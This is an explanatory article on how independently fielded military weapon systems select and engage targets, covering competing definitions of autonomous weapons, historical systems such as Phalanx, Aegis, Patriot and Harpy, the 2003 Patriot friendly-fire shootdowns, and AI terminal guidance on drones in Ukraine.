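# How Independently Do Fielded Military AI Systems Operate?

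## What does it mean for a weapon to operate independently?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Selecting and engaging a target means picking out a particular object or person and applying force to it. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 21 November 2026, those states failed to agree to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the opponents. The conference instead gave its Group of Governmental Experts two more years to draft a text, without settling whether it will be binding.

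*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) attributes the slow pace partly to recurring disputes over definitions. A drone that flies a preset route with no pilot operates independently in one sense, and so does a missile that steers itself through its last few seconds, but neither has to choose its target, which is the part people argue about. In the sense at issue, a weapon operates independently when it selects and engages targets with no person steering it or approving the strike. Under direct control, a person steers the system or approves each strike as it happens.

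### From detection to impact

Militaries commonly divide a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose an army is hunting tanks near a front line. In the find step, a drone's camera picks up a shape at the edge of a wood, and an analyst or image-recognition software flags it as a possible tank. Fixing means establishing exactly where the object is and what it is, and tracking means following it as it moves. In the target step, someone decides whether to attack this tank, checks that the law allows it, chooses a weapon and gets approval. The engage step covers the launch, the flight and the last stretch before impact, where many munitions rely on terminal guidance, software that steers them onto a target that a person has usually already chosen. In the assess step, someone checks whether the tank was destroyed, and the army starts again if necessary.

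An army can automate any of these steps and leave the others to people. Lundgren and Wood conclude that it makes more sense to talk about autonomous functions than autonomous vehicles, and that some functions carry much higher stakes than others. They worry much less about software that follows a tank a soldier has already identified than about a system that finds its own target and then passes the tracking to a human. The number of automated steps is therefore a poor guide to how independently a weapon operates. A strike might use software for five of the six steps and still depend on a person at the "target" step, while nobody chooses a landmine's victim even though the mine does no tracking or assessment.

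Much of the software now entering the early steps of targeting is decision-support software, which proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to accept or reject and does not control weapons. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) distinguishes these systems, which inform a person's decision to use force, from autonomous weapons, which apply it. He expects autonomous weapons to take over only the last part of target selection for the foreseeable future, because a munition carries far less computing power than a headquarters does. They typically match sensor data against a target profile that people wrote beforehand.

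The operator's role makes the word "select" ambiguous. Suppose an operator tells a weapon to search a zone for vehicles of a certain description, and the weapon finds one and destroys it. If selecting includes choosing the category, as Sari points out, the human did part of it and the selection was never fully automatic. If selecting means only finding the particular vehicle, the machine did all of it, but only because that definition leaves out the human's contribution. Sari suggests focusing less on the word and more on how operator and machine divide the work.

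That division matters under the laws of war, which require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Operators can check a particular tank before launch, but if they have chosen only "tanks" as the target, they cannot yet check the one the weapon will find. The Red Cross suggests that operators must finish the check before launch. Sari argues that they can't, because he reads the duty as applying to the actual object under attack, which means it continues after launch.

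### Autonomous, unmanned and AI-enabled

A weapon can fit any one of these three terms without fitting the others, although news reports often treat them as synonyms. "Unmanned" means only that no one is aboard. A tracked robot with a machine gun is unmanned, but it has almost no autonomy if a soldier drives it by radio and aims and fires the gun. A warship may have a crew of hundreds and also carry a radar-guided gun with a mode in which it searches for incoming missiles and shoots at them without waiting for anyone. In that mode, the gun is an autonomous weapon even though the ship is manned.

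"AI-enabled" describes how a system works internally, not how independently it operates. An old pressure mine has a spring and a fuse but no computer, yet it acts alone for as long as it lies in the ground. Software that sorts thousands of surveillance images into a ranked list for an officer may use the most advanced machine learning available, but it doesn't strike anything. The US definitions deliberately exclude technical sophistication. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), they depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets.

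A weapon does not have to deliberate to operate independently. Lundgren and Wood hold that machines only "execute processes" and do not make decisions in any sense that matters to ethics or law. Even if they are right, we can still say that a weapon "selects" a target. A mine selects a victim roughly as a mousetrap selects a mouse, and that sense of the word is enough for asking whether a person chose the victim.

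### In, on and off the loop

Military writers describe the operator's role by its place in a control loop. A person is *in* the loop if each strike needs their approval, *on* the loop if the weapon acts by itself while they watch and can stop it, and *off* the loop if they have no part after activation (American documents mostly use "out of the loop"). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches these terms to Pentagon categories, with a human in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for supervised autonomous weapons, and out of the loop for "full autonomy."

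The Pentagon's own definition of an autonomous weapon also includes supervised systems, since these too can fire without human approval. The well-known phrase "human in the loop" isn't official. Before the Pentagon revised its policy in 2023, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase never appeared in that policy. The policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, though it did require a senior review for most of them.

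The loop terms are useful shorthand, but each one reduces a whole strike to a single label. An operator "on the loop" may have several minutes and a clear picture of the situation, or only two seconds before a missile hits the ship. If an enemy jams the radio link to a supervised drone, the supervisor is no longer on the loop. A soldier who fires a homing missile is in the loop when approving the strike but has no control over it after launch.

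### What the competing definitions count

The most quoted definition comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and calls a weapon system autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The next sentence of the directive, also given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the January 2023 revision deleted the word "human" before "operator". The directive defines an operator as a person elsewhere, so the deletion matters less than it might seem.

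The same directive defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* sums up the difference as one of "target judgment". That seems right for the clear cases, but the phrase "specific target groups" also covers weapons that pick individual targets within a group. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, describes an American missile designed to carry six anti-armour submunitions. A human would choose a concentration of vehicles, the missile would release the submunitions above it, and each submunition would search for a vehicle and attack it. Under the Pentagon's wording, this is a semi-autonomous weapon because an operator selected the group, even though the submunition picked the individual vehicle.

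The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that watches over the laws of war, uses almost the same test, whether a weapon selects and engages one or more targets "without human intervention". But it disagrees with the United States about regulation. The Red Cross wants a treaty that preserves "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that people must have enough knowledge of, and power over, each use of force, while the United States argued in Geneva for voluntary norms.

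China's working paper for the Geneva talks, *CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6* (2022), lists five characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. Such a weapon carries a lethal payload, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings until its abilities exceed what people expected. A weapon that is fully autonomous by the Pentagon's definition would not have all five if it had an off switch. Another Chinese position paper used nearly the same list to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general. A commentator at Lawfare argued of that paper that banning such weapons could serve as a symbol while implicitly legitimising work on semi-autonomous or even fully autonomous ones.

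Britain once had a similarly high bar. Its defence ministry's 2017 doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", and then announced that the country possessed no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, which found the phrase in a British definition from 2011, took it to imply something close to general, self-aware artificial intelligence and thought it highly unlikely that any state would countenance building such a weapon. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition for the sake of the announcement. (Later British doctrine softened the wording.)

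The number of autonomous weapons in existence depends on the definition. Under the Pentagon's or the Red Cross's definition, they are common, and some are decades old. Lundgren and Wood name anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters, along with missile-interception systems and even landmines. (The Pentagon's directive doesn't cover mines, but they still fit its definition.) If the term covers only weapons designed to attack people, the interceptors no longer count. Requiring machine learning as well rules out the old mines and leaves a much shorter list of recent systems. Under China's criteria, or Britain's old doctrine, the number is at or near zero. A minister who denies having any autonomous weapons and a campaigner who insists that armies have used them for decades may therefore both be right about the same arsenal.

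The closest thing to an international answer is a characterisation that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" and "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" so as to cause loss of life, without intervention by the system's human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari calls the formula a mixed success. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser, so in a network where any of several sensors might spot the target and any of several launchers might fire, nobody can be sure in advance which components make up the weapon.

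The word "lethal" is also a problem because, as Lundgren and Wood point out, a system built to shoot down missiles can kill people if the debris lands on a town. An earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (December 2025), did settle one point: a weapon stays within the definition even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Without a provision like this, a state could exempt almost any weapon by limiting its targets to a category such as tanks.

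Delegations reached consensus on the text without agreeing on what it requires. Türkiye's delegation said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgment do not demand "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. In the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference*, Austria welcomed the report but complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

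In a draft dated 3 November 2026, Lundgren and Wood would rather stop looking for a single definition. They start from a base definition close to the Pentagon's. They add "machine-based", because soldiers and trained combat dogs also select and engage targets without further input, and "if properly functioning", so that a weapon doesn't escape regulation when it breaks down. Users then add the modules their purpose requires: the level of autonomy, the functions that have it, or whether the weapon targets people or objects. This is sensible for scholars and engineers. It helps diplomats less, since a treaty must still specify which combination it restricts, and they will argue over which modules to include as they have argued over the definition.

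Lundgren and Wood are more critical of definitions that demand more of the machine. Their main example, by Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that rewrites its own behaviour could never pass the legal review that states owe every new weapon, so accepting the definition would decide the case against autonomous weapons before anyone has argued it. The objection looks too strong, because the wording they quote says only that a system *may* be able to change its own rules. The definition does require a system to change its internal states, but nearly every computer does that.

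### Five questions to ask of any weapon

The definitions combine several questions: who sets the type of target, who picks the individual target, who approves the strike, whether a person can stop it, and how large an area the weapon may search and for how long. The answers differ considerably among three familiar weapons.

| | Landmine | Remotely piloted drone | Homing missile |
|---|---|---|---|
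| **Who sets the type of target?** | The designer and the soldiers who lay it, by choice of trigger (for a pressure mine, anything heavy enough) | The crew and their commanders | The designer, by choice of seeker (a hot engine, for instance), and the person who fires it |
| **Who picks the individual target?** | No person; the mine goes off under whoever or whatever trips it | The crew | Usually the person who fires it |
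| **Who approves the strike?** | Nobody, once soldiers have laid the mine | The crew or a commander, each time | The person who fires it, before launch |
| **Can a person stop it?** | Only by finding and clearing the mine beforehand | Yes, up to the release of the weapon | Usually not after launch |
| **How large an area and time?** | One spot, possibly for decades | A wide area for hours, but people do the searching | A narrow field ahead of the missile, for seconds or minutes |

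A drone is easy to classify because its crew controls it directly, even if it is flying thousands of kilometres away from them. The homing missile shows why it isn't enough to ask whether a person can stop the weapon. CNAS dates the combat debut of the heat-seeking AIM-9 to 1958, and a missile of that kind, like a bullet, can't be recalled once fired. In its ordinary use it still isn't an autonomous weapon, because a pilot chose the aircraft it is chasing. It may follow a flare or the wrong aircraft, but that is a failure to carry out the pilot's choice. If the pilot instead fired the same missile into a patch of sky with no particular aircraft in mind and left the seeker to find one, its classification would change, because the pilot would not have chosen the target.

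A mine no longer operates independently if a soldier watches the road and sets off the charge by wire, because the soldier then picks the victim and approves the strike.

Nobody chooses an ordinary mine's individual target or approves the attack, so any test based only on those two criteria would count the mine as independent. It searches a very small area, but it is dangerous because it can stay active for decades. The soldiers who lay it may know who uses the path that week, but not who will use it in twenty years. A loitering munition, an expendable drone that waits over an area before diving on a target, can search many square kilometres for perhaps an hour. The larger the area or the longer the search, the less the person who activates the weapon can know about what it will find.

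### From proposal to routine use

The sixth thing to establish about each system is its stage of development, because a weapon's planned independence matters little if nobody has built it. A *proposal* is an idea in a planning document, budget request or company brochure. A *prototype* is a working system that engineers have built and tested, usually on a range and often in front of customers. In a *one-off combat trial*, somebody uses the prototype in a war once or a few times, perhaps with the maker's staff present. A system is *fielded* when an armed force has issued it to units and they use it in operations. It is in *routine use* when those units treat it as ordinary equipment, with spare parts, trained operators and no need for special permission each time they use it.

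Each step requires different evidence, but writers often conflate the steps. For example, Lundgren and Wood describe swarming, in which drones coordinate with one another in a group, as not yet fully mature. They also refer to progress that developers claim, including a successful test of several aircraft that the manufacturer Quantum Systems announced in 2024. Such an announcement is decent evidence of a prototype, but it doesn't establish that any unit has the system. The same caution applies to CNAS's sentence about the missile with six submunitions, which describes what the missile "was designed to" do. Better evidence of fielding would be procurement records, statements from the units themselves, or wreckage that independent investigators have examined.

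The Pentagon defines autonomy by what a weapon *can* do, and many weapons have more than one mode. An army may issue such a weapon to every brigade but have operators approve each shot. The weapon is then fielded and, by definition, autonomous, even though its independent mode may never have been used outside testing. Sales figures and photographs from the front can show that a weapon has been fielded, but establishing which mode the operator chose requires testimony from operators, data from the weapon, or evidence of a strike that nobody could have directed.

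## Which weapons have long picked their own targets?

In 1980, the US Navy fitted the aircraft carrier USS *Coral Sea* with Phalanx, a gun that could find an incoming missile by radar, classify it as a threat and shoot at it without anyone pressing a trigger. Phalanx used fixed rules rather than machine learning, and navies still rely on it. Missile batteries, artillery shells and a drone that can also pick their own targets entered service over the next two decades or so. Because these weapons are old, researchers can use manuals, combat records and accident inquiries to work out what the machine did and what people did.

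### A gun that fires without an order

Phalanx is a gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft. Its radar sweeps the air around the ship. When an object appears, the computer measures its distance, speed and course, and works out whether it threatens the ship. If it does, a second radar tracks it, and the gun turns towards it and, in automatic mode, opens fire. The radar also tracks the gun's rounds, so the computer can correct the aim during the burst. The system then checks whether the target is gone and looks for the next one. *MK 15* (2021), a U.S. Navy fact sheet, gives a rate of 4,500 rounds a minute and a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds of firing. It also calls Phalanx the only deployed gun of its type that does all of this by itself, although the Dutch-designed Goalkeeper arguably does too.

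Phalanx classifies targets crudely. It reacts to movement rather than recognising a missile the way image software recognises a tank, and it cannot query an aircraft to check whether the aircraft is friendly.

The crew decide when to switch the gun on and which mode to use. In manual mode, the gun finds and tracks the target and recommends firing, but a person has to fire. In automatic mode, an operator can override the gun and break off the engagement. The current version also has control stations where operators can identify a target by eye before the gun engages, according to manufacturer RTX's page *Last line of defense*.

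A human override only helps if the operator has time to use it. In January 2024, the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun against a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile of the ship in the Red Sea, according to a defence official cited in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely on Tuesday* (2024). A cruise missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about seven seconds. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, describes the engagement as the gun's first use in that conflict.

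During the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx gun in an automatic mode when the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips meant to confuse an Iraqi missile. The gun fired at the chaff and hit the *Missouri* with four rounds, injuring nobody. This accident is better evidence of automatic operation than a successful interception, which doesn't establish which mode the crew had chosen.

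### Aegis and its rules of engagement in software

Aegis, which first went to sea on an American cruiser in 1983, does a similar job over a much larger area. It connects a warship's radars, computers and missile launchers. The crew write rules in advance that combine factors such as an object's speed, height, course and response to a friend-or-foe query. When an object matches the rules, Aegis either recommends a launch or launches by itself unless someone stops it, depending on the mode. The most automatic mode is for attacks too fast or too large for people to handle one missile at a time.

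People made the decision to fire in Aegis's worst disaster. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members misread the data and reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, and the captain authorised the launch.

In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier. One hit a jet, whose two crew members had ejected just before. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and blamed a pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the ship's friend-or-foe system was faulty, so the returning jets appeared as unknown contacts to a shift that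 had just taken over and did not know about the fault. None of these findings involves an automatic firing mode, but they resemble what had gone wrong with Patriot two decades earlier.

### Patriot's second mode

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based air and missile defence system. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

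A systems engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile, and in a nuclear war its users would have tolerated many mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. The army first fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance not to use the automatic mode at all.

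That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles came in too fast for operators to manage each step. Hawley thinks the army left the war far too confident. It then cut training, reduced the experience of its crews, and did not act on a paper he wrote in 1992 warning about automatic operation. He is not a neutral source on his own predictions, but he reports that an army investigator later said the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

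### Two shootdowns in 2003

During the 2003 invasion, Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, and Patriot engaged all nine. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US defence secretary, judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Over the same thirty days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties through airspace that about 60 Patriot units were monitoring. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate could get someone killed.

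The first victims were the crew of a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated a radar-homing anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. Patriot sent a friend-or-foe query and got no answer, most likely because a power fault had disabled the Tornado's transponder without warning its crew. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They launched a missile, which killed both men aboard. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names them as Kevin Main and David Williams.

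The British inquiry traced the false symbol to criteria "programmed into the Patriot computer", which a descending jet fitted. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have covered only those Iraq was known to have. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler friend-or-foe signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led Patriot to reclassify it, but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

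*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but considered the rules themselves a contributory factor. On the British account, the soldiers were in the loop because they launched the missile, but nearly all the information they could base that decision on came from the computer whose classification they were supposed to be checking.

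On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq. Accounts of his death differ. According to a Central Command summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

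Hawley, who led the army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot crews, gives a different account. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Interference between radars then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that crews should prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. Hawley thinks the interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's jet instead.

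In Central Command's account, people approved the strike on the basis of a false classification, whereas in Hawley's, nobody knowingly approved it and a person's order only removed the last obstacle to an automatic launch. Central Command's summary was written closer to the events, but only Hawley's version explains how operators came to mistake a jet for a much faster missile. His version also fits the Defense Science Board's finding that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Hawley says an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have aborted the missile in flight, but Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

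The Defense Science Board recommended more "operator involvement and control", supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley is less hopeful about supervision, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over within a minute. He calls an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". He still wants automatic operation for mass missile attacks, when operators who insisted on approving each shot could be overwhelmed. The two positions are compatible, but the board's remedy will not work without the long training that Hawley says the army had still not provided by 2017. In the short run, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, and they fired no more missiles in that campaign.

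People also shoot down friendly aircraft when no automated battery is involved. Kuwaiti defences brought down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and early suspicion fell on a Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The 2003 cases therefore can't show that Patriot's error rate was worse than that of people working alone, though they do show that an operator's approval may add very little protection.

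### Munitions that search for tanks and radars

Sensor-fused munitions also pick their own targets on the ground. The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS are artillery shells that each release two submunitions over an area where gunners expect armoured vehicles. As a submunition falls, its sensors scan an area of ground about 200 metres across. If they detect something that matches an armoured vehicle, the submunition fires a metal slug at it. Otherwise, it is designed to destroy itself. The gunners choose the area and the kind of target, but the submunition picks the individual vehicle. Ukraine has used both shells since 2022. The larger American version, a bomb with 40 such warheads, was first used in combat in Iraq in 2003, and its maker stopped producing it in 2016.

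Writers on the subject often list these weapons alongside others that were never fielded. For example, *Killer Robots*, by the philosopher Sparrow (2007), describes LOCAAS, an American munition meant to search 33 square miles for targets and choose how to configure its warhead, but the programme ended without fielding it.

The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, does search on that scale. It is a loitering munition that launches from a canister on a truck or ship, flies to an area its users have chosen and listens for radar signals. When it detects a signal of a type stored in its memory, it dives on the transmitter. Its users don't need to know beforehand that the radar is there. Israel has sold the Harpy to several countries, including China and India, so there is good evidence that armed forces have it. There is less evidence of what it has done in combat,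 partly because reports confuse it with the Harop, a later, related weapon that sends video to an operator who picks the target. The Harop's record in the fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan is therefore not evidence of how the Harpy performs when it picks its own targets.

The answers below are for each weapon's most automatic mode. In the other modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, a person approves each engagement.

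| | Phalanx | Aegis | Patriot | Sensor-fused munitions | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the type of target?** | Designers and crew, by limits on speed and course | The crew, by rules they write beforehand | Designers and the army, by classification criteria | Designers, by choice of sensors | Designers and users, by a list of radar signals |
| **Who picks the individual target?** | The gun's computer | The ship's computers | The battery's computer | Each submunition | The munition |
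| **Who approves the strike?** | Nobody, once the mode is on | Nobody, once the mode is on | Nobody, once the mode is on and launchers are ready | Nobody, after firing | Nobody, after launch |
| **Can a person stop it?** | Yes, within seconds | Yes, if they act in time | Yes, even in flight | No | Not normally |
| **How large an area and time?** | About a mile around the ship, for seconds per target | Many miles around the ship, for minutes | Many miles around the battery, for minutes | About 200 metres across, for seconds | A wide area, for hours |
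| **In service in 2026?** | Yes, at sea and on land | Yes, in the US and several allied navies | Yes, in the US and more than a dozen other countries | Yes, in several European armies and Ukraine | Yes, in Israel and some export customers |

### Narrow targets and small areas

These weapons have been in use for decades, and most states have not tried to ban them. The usual explanation is that the weapons respond to a narrow signature, target machines rather than people, defend a fixed site or a ship, and operate for a short time. Someone who switches on Phalanx in the open sea can foresee nearly everything it might shoot at, because very few harmless objects fly at a warship at missile speed. American policy reflects this reasoning. The Pentagon's directive waives its special senior review for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided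 they don't select people as targets.

The states that drafted the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions made a similar judgment about ground attack. They considered submunitions that find their own targets an improvement on those that scatter explosives over an area. The treaty, which more than 100 states have joined, exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each is heavy enough, can disable itself, and can "detect and engage a single target object". SMArt 155 and BONUS qualify for this exemption.

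Since 2021, the Red Cross has wanted to turn these features into binding rules. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. It would allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, limit how long and over what area they operate, keep them away from civilians, and require that someone supervise them and be able to intervene. It bases these rules on how much the person who activates the weapon can foresee.

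*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, accepts much of the reasoning but opposes blanket prohibitions. It treats attacks on equipment as mostly a matter of recognising objects. An anti-tank weapon may hit a civilian construction vehicle that resembles a tank, but its users can predict that error, so the article favours judging the particular attack rather than the weapon. It also argues that machines can already recognise uniforms and gestures of surrender, which would weaken the case for protecting people by a separate rule. However, recognising raised hands is much harder than detecting a fast object over the sea, and Phalanx's long record is not evidence that a machine can recognise surrender reliably.

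Patriot also complicates the explanation. It was defending ground troops and looking for missiles, as the theory recommends, but its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that they included a descending jet. How narrow a signature is depends on what else is in the area. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, from the Australian Army, concludes that automatic systems "will work within the parameters given to them".

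The Harpy only partly fits this explanation. It looks for a machine with a distinctive signal, but attacking a machine can also kill people, since a radar may have a crew beside it and a tank has one inside. The Harpy selects targets more narrowly than the anti-radiation missiles described in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, which generally head for the strongest radio source they detect and can't tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. But matching a signal to a list identifies only the type of radar, so the Harpy can't detect whether the enemy has moved the radar beside a hospital since launch.

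The Harpy fails the other two conditions outright. It attacks far from the people who launched it, and it may search for hours while the situation changes, normally with no way to call it off. Yet the best-known diplomatic dispute about it, when the United States pressed Israel in 2004 and 2005 over work on China's Harpys, concerned China's military strength, not the absence of an operator. States seem to have tolerated the Harpy because radars are usually military and few governments were thinking about autonomy when it appeared, so its acceptance is weak evidence that they would accept other weapons that search an area for targets. Its users could bring it closer to the Red Cross's limits by sending it against a known air-defence site in empty desert, with a small search area and a short flight. A treaty that regulated only the design of weapons would treat that attack the same as an hours-long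 search over a city.

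## How much do AI-guided drones in Ukraine decide for themselves?

With most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, a pilot searches for and picks the target, and software takes over for the last few hundred metres. A Harpy, by contrast, finds a radar on its own within an area its users choose. The most common AI-guided drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Both armies use FPV drones in huge numbers and have been adding software that can finish an attack when the pilot loses contact.

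### A strike from launch to impact

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, describes how VGI-9, a typical Ukrainian guidance system, works. The pilot flies the drone towards the front and watches the video, part of which is enlarged to make targets easier to recognise. If jamming disrupts the radio link on the way, the pilot can switch on a kind of cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. The pilot then finds a target, such as a truck, confirms what it is and locks the system onto it. From then on the software flies the drone, though the pilot can still nudge it towards a weaker part of the target while the link lasts. If the link fails, the drone completes the dive alone.

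The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, showed CSIS a similar system. The pilot finds a moving truck and flips one switch to mark it, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then finds the truck in each new video frame while another flies the drone. Neither algorithm assesses whether the truck is worth attacking.

This is terminal guidance, and it leaves the choice of target to a person, as an ordinary homing missile does. The drone pilot can see the target more closely than a fighter pilot can before committing to the attack, because the drone carries its camera almost all the way there. But once the link is gone, the pilot can't call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the truck.

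### Why jamming pushes the last stretch onto software

Radio links tend to fail as a drone nears its target, when the pilot needs them most. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out a drone's control signal within about 200 to 300 metres. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's own jamming often interferes with its drones too. A drone can also lose contact when it dives behind a hill or a building. If the pilot locks onto a target from outside the jammed area, the drone can cross that area without the link.

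The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, and a truck at 60 kilometres per hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time. The newsletter Trench Art describes a former drone operator, Jajcay, who came home disillusioned with FPV drones because jamming stopped them easily. It argues that terminal guidance has since largely solved that problem.

To get around jamming, both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect and which keeps the pilot in control until impact. In *Mapping the MilTech War*, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) even say that the cable drone made the electronic arms race obsolete when it appeared in 2024. But a cable adds weight and can snag or break, so there is still demand for guidance software.

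Ukraine also wants more autonomy because it is short of soldiers. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that frontline units are at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength and that one brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to take operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy. The shortage of pilots creates pressure to automate far more of each mission than jamming does. An army can overcome jamming by automating only the last few hundred metres of flight, but someone still has to fly each drone to the area and look for a target, so doing without that person requires automating the search as well.

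### How far the drone flies unaided

In combat, AI-guided drones usually fly unaided for somewhere between the last few hundred metres and the last kilometre. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (2026), citing the British outlet Forces News, gives the distance as the final several hundred metres. CSIS found that the distance at which software could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. One manufacturer, ZIR System, advertises target lock at one kilometre and unaided operation up to three.

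Drones cover these distances very quickly. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses widely, locks on from an average of 300 to 500 metres and can dive at up to 200 kilometres per hour, according to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026). At that speed, the last 500 metres take nine seconds. The pilot is out of contact for about as long as with a short-range missile, and little can change in that time that the pilot could have acted on anyway.

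Navigation software can run unaided for much longer. A long-range drone may fly hundreds of kilometres without a pilot or GPS, keeping to its route by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. The route still leads to a place that people chose.

### Where the hit rates come from

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, the most quoted figure for the benefit of this software. CSIS concludes that armies can often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

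These numbers come from interviews. CSIS says that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, which is reassuring but much weaker evidence than a count of flights. Some of those interviewed also sell the software. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, a small attack drone from the Hornet's maker, advertises a similar rate of over 70 percent direct hits, but this is not independent confirmation. DroneXL (2026) reported the pamphlet's figure, citing a New York Times reporter who obtained the pamphlet.

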